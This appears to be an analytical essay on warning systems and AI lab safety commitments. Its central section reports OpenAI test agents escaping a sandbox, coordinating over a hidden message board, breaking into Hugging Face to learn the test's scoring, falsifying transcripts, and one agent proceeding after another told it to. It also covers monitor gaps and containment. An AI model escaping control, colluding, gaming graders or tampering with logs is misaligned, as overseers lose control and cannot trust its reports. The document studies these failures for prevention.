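In Bangladesh, volunteers start work when the warning reaches a set signal number, without needing a minister's approval first. In Valencia the phone alert had to wait for a committee's decision, and at Camp Mystic the whole response depended on Eastland's judgement. He watched the weather more closely than anyone else at the camp and had promoted flood safety for years, but no one else knew at what point he would abandon the plan to stay indoors.

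What happens by default matters as much as who has the authority to act. If a warning arrives and nobody answers the phone, most of these systems do nothing. A camp could reverse that with a rule such as "After a flash flood warning, every cabin walks uphill unless the director cancels it within ten minutes." If the director is asleep, the campers still leave, and the risk is an unnecessary walk rather than a drowning. A camp can test such a rule by rehearsing it. One practice evacuation at Camp Mystic would have revealed that the fire procedure was written for three counsellors per cabin, when seven cabins had two.

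An AI developer has the same problem when a monitor raises an alarm at night. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for critical security alarms already makes pausing the default, but the rule will work at that hour only if the person on duty can stop an expensive training run without waking an executive, and has practised doing it.

### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

Acting by default produces false alarms, and officials often hesitate because they fear that people will stop heeding warnings. In Bangladesh, some survivors of Cyclone Sidr told researchers that they had stayed at home partly because a tsunami warning two months earlier had been a false alarm.

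The best evidence for this effect comes from American tornadoes. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas that differed in the share of warnings that were false alarms. Similar tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people where that share was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference between areas. Simmons and Sutter controlled for tornado strength and other factors, but areas with many false alarms may differ in ways they could not measure.

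Studies of what people do are less consistent. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, questioned South Carolina residents after two hurricanes in one summer threatened their coast and then struck North Carolina. The first false alarm had little influence on whether people evacuated for the second hurricane. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had volunteers decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, and varied how often the advice they received was wrong. Very high rates of false alarm led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no clear difference. People were more likely to follow the advice and made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of frost.

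False alarms probably do make people less likely to respond to later warnings, but the effect is small enough that it rarely justifies withholding a warning. Suppose a flood service warns of 45% of floods and 80% of people respond, so 36% of those in danger move. If the service issued warnings more readily, it might warn of 90% of floods, with false alarms cutting the response to 70%, and 63% would move. The gain would disappear if the response fell to 40%. Simmons and Sutter thought that American tornado warnings were already near the point where more warnings would save no more lives.

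A rule to evacuate at every flash flood warning can require very few evacuations at a single site. In the summers from 2002 to 2007, the weather service issued 34 flash flood warnings that covered Camp Mystic. In October 2007 it began drawing warnings around individual storms instead of whole counties. Between then and 1 July 2025, the camp received two warnings during its season. Under this rule, the Eastlands would have sent every cabin uphill in the rain only twice in those 17 years.

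## What OpenAI knew before its agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. An *agent* is a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools. OpenAI's staff had noticed related behaviour in May, June and early July. After the June alarm they had two weeks to act, far longer than officials in Valencia or Texas had.

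The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI meant them to work separately and offline, each in a *sandbox*, a virtual computer closed off from other systems. They could still reach one internal service, which they used to download software. Agents left messages for one another on that service and exploited flaws in it to get onto the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. The effort was wasted because the agents had already worked out the answers, and the extra check they were trying to fool did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test.

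Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied private code and some internal data. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited. The same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

### The warnings in order

The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and its shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

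| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message, asking others for a missing file |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents going online without permission |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the download service |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to agents in ExploitGym that are using the service to exchange messages and move through the network. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
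| 4 July | Heavy use by the agents knocks the service out |
| 5 July | Staff discover the takeover, open a security incident and shut the service down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume with a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents are online again and start a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
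| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |

OpenAI took nine days to find out what its agents had done. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites people who told Reuters that the company noticed only after someone had notified the FBI. It found the break-in while investigating a 19 July alert about an attack on OpenAI itself.

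On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face had described an unusually automated intrusion, and OpenAI had discovered 12 days earlier that its own agents had taken over an internal service. Apparently nobody at OpenAI had yet connected the two incidents.

The *New York Times* reported in September 2026 that employees had also warned executives by email that the monitoring was weak. If so, executives knew about the gap, although a general complaint about monitoring is less urgent than news that agents are already online.

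Other warnings were in OpenAI's files, but nobody had looked for them. When staff reviewed old training records after the incident, they found that agents in one training run had increasingly probed the systems around them and had sometimes earned rewards for it. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had also become more frequent.

OpenAI had another warning sign in the test itself. ExploitGym had said that some of its tasks might be impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by an OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700 (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). OpenAI could have removed the unsolved tasks, but some may have been solvable, and it takes hard tasks to show whether a new model is better than the last.

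### Why nobody was watching the agents

OpenAI already had a suitable tool in its *chain-of-thought monitors*, AI systems that read the reasoning a model writes down as it works and flag signs of cheating, sabotage or theft. Before the incident, these monitors covered many of the company's large training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests in which agents attacked Hugging Face.

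According to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), about 95% of the agents involved ran on a single unreleased model. This model did most of the damage, and OpenAI had trained it to be very persistent. Only a few OpenAI researchers used it, so the monitors were not watching it.

OpenAI explained that it had concentrated its monitoring on coding agents, not on research work. An employee told Booth that models under evaluation run on a separate system, which OpenAI did not monitor by default. OpenAI had also deliberately reduced the safeguards, because it cannot measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to do it.

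That last reason is a good reason to switch off the classifiers that block hacking, but it doesn't apply to a monitor that only watches, which would not lower the score. The large amount of computing power that monitoring uses may also have been a factor, but OpenAI does not give that as a reason.

OpenAI says its present monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may well be true, but the company also used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so we can't infer how the June version would have done. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and on 27 June they received one, investigated it, and let the test continue.

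The company also found that agents can be over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems when they run with the software and instructions that ChatGPT customers get. If that reduction had held in July, about seven agents would have attacked instead of 700. But the agents shared whatever they discovered, so seven might still have been enough to break into Hugging Face.

### What the framework required of internal tests

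OpenAI never intended to release the research model, so the Preparedness Framework's commitments about releasing models rated High did not apply to it. The framework would have required safeguards during development only if the model had been rated Critical.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts took the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached Critical. The July attack resembles the framework's definition of that level, since agents found unknown flaws and broke into a working company without human direction. OpenAI had rated the GPT-5.6 models High because they could not complete an attack alone. In July the agents worked together, and METR's investigators concluded that they reached some milestones that none of them could have reached separately. A rating based on single agents would not reflect this.

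The framework could also apply its stricter development rules too late. A lab has to reduce a model's safeguards to test whether it is Critical, so rules that depend on the result take effect only after the riskiest test is over. A lab can avoid this by treating every powerful new model as Critical until tests show otherwise. OpenAI has since moved in this direction with its Astra model and has promised to extend the framework to training.

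### Where the warnings stopped

Axios reported that experts had warned for years that AI models would one day carry out complicated cyberattacks. That warning is too vague to pass the four tests for a usable warning. A better warning came in April 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access during internal use. Booth recounts that a researcher there found out from an email the model sent.

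OpenAI's own warnings were even better. By 27 June, staff had identified the test, the service and the behaviour. They did not know Hugging Face would be the victim, but they didn't need to know that to close the agents' route out.

A feasible mitigation also existed. On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, cut the research environment's outside connections and stopped agents from reaching the download service, none of which required a new invention. Heidy Khlaaf, who has audited safety systems in nuclear plants and once worked for OpenAI as a contractor, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that the link to the download service meant this one was never truly sealed. Nuclear operators often physically disconnect such systems from the internet.

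On the remaining test, whether the warning reached someone with the power to act, the record is mixed. The June alert reached on-call staff who at least advised on whether to stop. The May observation seems to have gone less far. OpenAI says that the message board and its importance were "not apparent" to the leaders who handled the July incident, although one team had seen the board in May and another had traced it in June. Those leaders therefore treated the incident as a broken service, when other staff already had evidence of agents cooperating to get out.

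Stopping the test on 27 June might only have delayed the attack. OpenAI stopped its hacking tests for two days in July and repaired the flaw it knew about, but within about a day of the restart the agents got online again through a different flaw. A pause would have helped only if staff had used it to remove the agents' route to the internet altogether or to switch on the monitors.

The fifth of the six steps from a warning to a working mitigation failed most visibly, because people had a confirmed warning and did not act on it. This was partly due to a failure at the second step. OpenAI has described no rule in force at the time that required somebody to stop a test if agents behaved in specified ways. On-call staff had to judge for themselves whether a strange event was serious, and stopping the test would have interrupted their colleagues' work.

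### Normalisation of deviance

Staff may also have become used to strange events, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan called *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on the very cold morning of 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The rubber seals in a joint of one booster rocket had failed to hold back hot gas.

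Engineers first found heat damage to a seal after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, though the design allowed for none. They studied the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. They did the same when later flights caused worse damage. Each safe return made a little more damage look normal. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying in such cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's managers withdrew the advice.

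The engineers mostly discussed flights on which seals had been damaged that night, and these included warm days as well as cold ones. The link to cold was clearer in the complete record, with damage on all four flights below 65°F (18°C) but on only 3 of about 19 warmer ones. A lab that keeps records only of its alarming tests could miss a pattern in the same way.

Vaughan studied the records and concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although many people believed they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. In her account, schedule pressure mattered because over several years it had shaped what everyone considered an acceptable risk.

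Some evidence from OpenAI fits this account. An employee told Booth that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company, and "we always try to patch them". The day before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, it revealed that another internal model had escaped its sandbox. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, models had also reportedly shut down monitoring systems in earlier tests. People who have seen several harmless escapes might easily decide to let a test continue after another one.

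But the Challenger engineers saw the whole pattern and accepted it in formal reviews, while at OpenAI different people saw different parts. The staff who found the takeover on 5 July also did not treat it as normal. They shut down the service that day and told its maker about the flaw the next day.

Underestimation of the risk explains more of the sequence of events. OpenAI's staff seem to have treated each escape as a software fault to repair rather than as evidence about what the agents would do next. That would explain why they restarted the tests after fixing one flaw, and why they approached Hugging Face as a worried customer. OpenAI says it did not yet understand the wider implications.

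There is less evidence of schedule pressure. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with OpenAI's training told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. This suggests overload, but not necessarily a deadline. The research model had no release date to meet, although restarting the tests after two days suggests some hurry.

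*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. This makes it less likely that the cause was peculiar to OpenAI. The incidents could have happened because companies across the industry underestimated their models, or because they were all hurrying.

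On the public evidence, underestimation best explains most of the sequence, and normalisation is most plausible for the decision of 27 June. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing how staff handled earlier alerts of the same kind. Vaughan's explanation would look strong if they had closed a dozen of them with the same advice, but weak if this alert was the first.

The answer matters because the remedies differ. A company that underestimates its models needs better tests of what they can do in groups, while one that has grown used to escapes needs a rule that staff cannot relax case by case and people outside the team to review the alerts.

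### Were the signs clear only afterwards?

OpenAI's defence is that the early signals are easier to recognise now. On 26 August, it wrote in its technical report that, with the benefit of hindsight, some signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the summary that they "should have" done so.

The defence deserves some weight because hindsight bias affects investigators too, and they have picked these few signs out of an enormous amount of data. OpenAI has not said how many other alerts its staff handled in those weeks or how many came to nothing. The observation in late May could have looked like a curiosity.

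It is a weaker defence for the 27 June alert. Staff had investigated that alert and confirmed that agents were communicating and moving through the network in ways nobody had allowed, so it was not a faint signal among many. They still had to decide whether the behaviour was dangerous enough to stop a test.

Pausing usually costs much less than an escape. Suppose a two-day pause costs $1 million in delayed research, and an agent's escape into another company's systems costs $50 million. By the cost-loss rule, staff should pause whenever the chance of an escape is above 2%. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's actual losses included long delays to its most important training.

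### What OpenAI promised to change

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all work with the research model and the models derived from it. It plans to prevent another incident through stronger containment, more monitoring, better training of the models, and clearer emergency procedures.

The monitoring rule is the most specific. OpenAI now requires monitors in training, and the same monitors must also run on all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour and start the 30-minute countdown for pausing the work. The company is also building a system that would end a test automatically if paged staff do not respond. On 27 June, by contrast, the test would continue unless someone stopped it.

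OpenAI is rewarding models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping, and is teaching them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. Both measures respond to what agents did in July, when one hesitated to attack Hugging Face because it had no permission, then carried on after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead.

The parts of the plan that would have mattered most on 27 June are less complete. Under "Changes made", OpenAI lists tools for stopping tests across the company and a severity scale for deciding when to raise the alarm, but it was still developing both and gives no completion dates. It also says that it will identify which teams must take part in a response and clarify who may pause the work, so in August it was still partly undecided who was responsible.

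### Six days of outside investigation

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's account that the company's monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing so much of the evidence against itself and for giving outsiders access before its own inquiry had finished.

The three reviewers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine. Each of them would have had to read about 72 a day to finish in that time. They relied on AI models instead, which they describe as often unreliable. According to Jackson and Ford, these included GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

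METR's investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR checked. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

OpenAI chose the period for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May observation and the discovery of the attack. It supplied a much fuller set of transcripts only for the last visit, and Greenblatt said the fuller set greatly changed the investigators' understanding of what had happened. The investigators never got access to the research model.

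OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what the investigators wrote. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the work. It stands by its conclusions, but admits that some of its drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by concern that the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

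These limits matter a great deal for the question of what OpenAI knew, though less for METR's main subject, which was how the agents behaved and reasoned. The company's handling of the incident was outside the investigators' remit, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, so almost everything public about the advice of 27 June comes from OpenAI. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October the company dismissed three safety researchers who had been involved in investigating the attack, and that they dispute its reasons.

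## Keeping a safety commitment when competitors do not

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training their most powerful models in autumn 2026 and acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. A lab that spends weeks on security while its rivals keep training may lose customers and staff, and a rival's model may pose the same danger anyway. Whether a lab keeps a promise to hold back therefore depends largely on what it expects the others to do.

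### Two versions of the race

Suppose two labs each choose whether to hold back until their safeguards are ready or to proceed without them. Each cell gives lab A's payoff first and lab B's second. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

Economists call this version a *prisoner's dilemma*:

| | B holds back | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A proceeds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

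Lab A does better by proceeding whatever Lab B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B proceeds. The same holds for B, so both labs proceed and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

The other version is a *stag hunt*, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts:

| | B holds back | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
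| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A proceeds** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here a lab that expects its rival to hold back wants to do the same, since it then gets 3 instead of 2. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A gets 3p on average by holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, by proceeding. The difficulty is that A must trust B enough to put p above one half before holding back is the better choice.

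A promise has very different effects in the two games.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided promise: "I will hold back" | B proceeds, so A gets 0 and B gets 4 | If B believes it, B holds back too, and both get 3 |
| Conditional promise: "I will hold back if you do" | Both get 3 if neither can go back on its word, and 1 otherwise | Both get 3 if each trusts the other, and neither gains by cheating |
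| Enforced rule: a penalty above 1 for proceeding | Both get 3 | Both get 3, even without trust |

The penalty must exceed 1 because a lab in the prisoner's dilemma gains exactly 1 by proceeding. In the stag hunt, a lab would hold back without a penalty if it were sure the other lab would too, and a penalty of that size gives it that assurance.

Labs also face the same choice again with each generation of models, which makes conditional promises stronger. Suppose each lab holds back until the other cheats, then proceeds in every later round. If a lab values each round at a fraction d of the one before, cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is worth 3/(1 − d) and cheating is worth 4 + d/(1 − d), so cooperating is better when d is above one third. If cheating goes undetected for one extra round, d must be above 0.58. Conditional promises are therefore weakest when the stakes are highest, because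 a lab that thinks the next model will settle the race cares little about later rounds.

Which game the labs are playing depends partly on how much danger they see. If proceeding alone brings a 4% chance of a catastrophe that would lower the lab's payoff by 50, its expected payoff falls from 4 to 2, and it would rather hold back if its rival does too. If the rival proceeds, the lab faces much the same danger either way, so it still wants to proceed.

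### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this idea in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They put students in Germany into groups of ten and gave each student 20 chips to keep or contribute. Ten of the chips cost 10 cents each to contribute, and the other ten cost €1 each. Every contributed chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15 from a separate fund. Members could propose a target and make pledges beforehand, but the pledges were not binding.

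With the threshold fixed at 150 chips, an equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. A student who expected the others to contribute 135 could spend €6 to avoid losing €15. The threat of catastrophe turned the problem into a stag hunt, and groups usually avoided the loss. This did not change when the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20.

Barrett and Dannenberg then made the threshold uncertain, with every value from 100 to 200 equally likely, and cooperation collapsed. Above 100 chips, each additional chip cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to the student who contributed it. With the ordinary 5-cent payment, a chip that could cost the student €1 was worth 20 cents to that student and €2 to the whole group. Each student gained by keeping €1 chips that the group needed, so the students again faced a prisoner's dilemma.

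*Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014) reports a second experiment, in which the same researchers varied the width of the uncertain range. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide, with a sharp change between the two. The payoffs of the 2012 game show roughly where such a change occurs. If the range is w chips wide, an extra chip is worth 0.05 + 15/w euros to the person who contributes it. This reaches €1 when w is about 16.

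AI companies are in a very different position from students playing once for small sums. There are only a few leading labs, they watch one another closely and they will deal with each other repeatedly, all of which should make cooperation easier. But they know far less about their threshold than the students did. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had hoped its capability thresholds would create agreement about when the whole industry should act, and that it had instead found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which was not enough to show that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time a long laboratory trial finished. The company could still take precautions itself, but it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

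### What Anthropic gave up in version 3

Before that month, Anthropic's policy was close to a one-sided promise. In version 2.2, Anthropic described it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. However, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world, on the reasoning that Anthropic would be adding little to the risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The 2023 version had a narrower exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state scaling up recklessly.

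Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

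The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. This table summarizes three of the four dangers covered in version 3.4.

| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as its level 3 safeguards | Make a strong case that neither misuse nor theft of the model makes catastrophe significantly more likely |
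| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more topics, and advise policymakers on early detection | Make that case even for well-funded teams |
| Dramatically speed up AI research | Do ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, test alignment, and publish risk reports | Make that case even for leading states and for the company's own staff, including its chief executive, and show that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself |

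The gap between the last two columns widens as the danger grows. In the top row, Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation continuously. In the bottom row, it expects to lead the industry but cannot guarantee safety alone. The security recommended in the bottom row is roughly level 4 on a five-level scale from the think tank RAND. When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it quoted RAND's view that the top level, meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, is "currently not possible".

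Anthropic's roadmap sets safety goals that the company pursues unilaterally. It calls them public goals, not hard commitments, and promises to avoid weakening them simply because it can't meet them. It has finished some early, including a February goal of finding ways past its own weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its *bug bounty*, which pays outsiders for discovering flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished this goal on 6 October, almost three months ahead of the target date. That is a better record than Britain's after Exercise Cygnus, but Anthropic itself chose the goal, judged that it had a moderate chance of success, and assessed the result. Finishing early shows that the company can complete what it plans, but it is little evidence that the plan is enough for the models it is building.

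In the risk reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic has to assess the danger that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument on eight numbered claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and lists ways the argument could be wrong. Readers can dispute each claim separately, which was hard to do with a bare statement that a model was below a threshold.

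The reporting rules also restrict how Anthropic may use the argument that a competitor would go ahead anyway. If Anthropic finds that the industry's models pose a high absolute risk and proceeds partly because its own contribution to that risk is small, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to seek regulation. If the argument about competitors plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

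### Promises that depend on competitors

The closest remaining thing to a pause commitment is in an appendix, which defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses the threshold for speeding up AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay development and release as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
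| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

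In the middle row, Anthropic makes the conditional promise from the stag hunt, to hold back if everyone else does. The top row covers a lab so far ahead that it can wait without losing its lead.

All three promises require evidence before they take effect, and Anthropic admits that it will often have too little to tell which situation it is in. When it doesn't know what its competitors are doing, the appendix requires no delay. A lab could instead commit to holding back unless it has strong evidence that a competitor is proceeding without safeguards. That would be a bigger sacrifice, and it would leave the lab exposed to a rival that hides its work. But under the current wording, two cautious labs that can't see each other's work could both proceed even though each was willing to stop.

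In April, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, lists version 3.4, from July, as the latest.

### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Karnofsky defended the rewrite by arguing that a forced pause would hurt the company and do the public little good. This is the outcome in the prisoner's dilemma where the lab that keeps its word gets a payoff of 0.

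RogerDearnaley, a LessWrong user, later made a similar argument with numbers in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If things have about an 80% chance of going well when your company moves quickly, but only 60% when a rival does, then stopping unilaterally is a bad bet.

That follows only if stopping has no effect on anybody else. Suppose the chance of a good outcome would be 90% if every lab slowed down, and that one lab's pause has a probability q of persuading the others. Pausing is then the better choice when:

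0.9q + 0.6(1 − q) > 0.8

This holds when q is above two thirds, which is a lot to expect from one company's example. The argument depends even more on the gap between 80% and 60%. Staff at every lab are likely to think their own lab is the careful one. If the true figure is 60% for all of them, a lab can stop without reducing safety, and stopping improves safety if even one rival follows.

In the LessWrong discussion of *responsible scaling policy v3*, one critic recalled that in several years of conversations, no Anthropic employee had described the company's policy as depending on other companies adopting a similar one. At most, employees had said that it would change as the company learned more. The critic also read the written policy as unconditional, and called the move to a conditional one "massive".

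The old escape clause weakens this complaint but doesn't remove it. Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its requirements if another developer created a serious danger without safeguards. By its own account, this had not happened when it changed the policy. However, the company made the change before it reached the levels at which the old policy might have required it to stop, and it published its reasons. So Anthropic seems to have withdrawn a promise in advance, which is better than secretly breaking it when it came due. The difference may not matter much to people who had relied on the promise when they joined the company or argued against regulation.

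In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI, an AI governance think tank, welcome the roadmap and the risk reports but point out that both still rely largely on the company's own account. They prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that nobody will follow. They worry most that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

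Two of the largest developers had already made their commitments partly conditional on what competitors did. In its framework of April 2025, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. OpenAI's safeguards therefore stay in force until a competitor releases such a system, while Google DeepMind's wording could excuse it from adopting its protocols in the first place.

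Anthropic can fairly say that its first policy influenced its rivals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and some companies later added classifiers against biological weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that, almost every time, those companies became much more interested in the practice after a few candidates had told them about it.

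In the prisoner's dilemma, a reputation of this kind raises the payoff for holding back, whereas the penalty lowers the payoff for not holding back. Holding back becomes the better choice if the reputation is worth more than 1. That is plausible for a safeguard that adds 1% to the cost of running a model, but much less so for a pause of several months. The practices that spread after 2023 were mostly documents and filters.

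### A threshold crossed in November

Anthropic soon had to apply the new policy to its most serious threshold, which concerns AI research. Models meet it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate and automation is a plausible reason. Doubling is a stricter condition than it sounds, because if the resources behind a model (counting computing power and better methods) normally grow ninefold in a year, doubled progress means growth of about 81 times (9 × 9) in the same time.

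The company has changed this definition repeatedly. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress was constant or slowing for other reasons. It conceded that the point at which AI starts to improve itself dramatically had "proven difficult to operationalize". The students in the second experiment faced an uncertain number on a known scale, whereas the scale for this threshold is still under discussion.

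On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones, according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, it had judged, though with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, and Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

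Anthropic deserves some credit for making a finding that it could have put off, since the evidence from its current models was unclear. The finding also fits Karnofsky's prediction that staff would report danger more readily once doing so no longer forced a pause. But the finding requires fairly little. Anthropic has to carry out its own plan for the threshold and get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a highly capable model. Neither of the appendix's two promises to delay seems likely to apply. One requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and Amodei thinks the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The other requires strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument, and that evidence is hard to get from outside those companies.

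### Six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had nevertheless postponed *pretraining* its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. He said the company had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and security for the weights than it had at the time. No incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei was prepared to postpone pretraining further.

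Anthropic delayed training because the safeguards were not good enough, which looks much like what the abandoned commitment would have required. The difference is that Anthropic chose the standard and the length of the delay, and could have chosen not to delay at all.

How much a delay hurts a company depends on the size of its lead. If Anthropic leads its nearest US rival by three months, a six-week delay uses up almost half of that lead. If it leads by one month, the same delay puts it behind. Amodei puts the lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so the delay would use about an eighth to a quarter of it. He still rejects a complete halt as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

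Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay changed. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining some models and moved its computers on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose such a pretence. Anthropic has also taken steps that are harder to fake. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that it moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to safety projects. Hundreds of colleagues would know if they were still doing their old jobs. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

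After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it in research to improve later models. If a new generation arrives every four months, two weeks is about 12% of the cycle, but the real slowdown will be smaller because researchers can keep working with the previous model. The rule is still useful practice, because a company that has never kept a new model from its researchers for two weeks would probably struggle to do so for six months.

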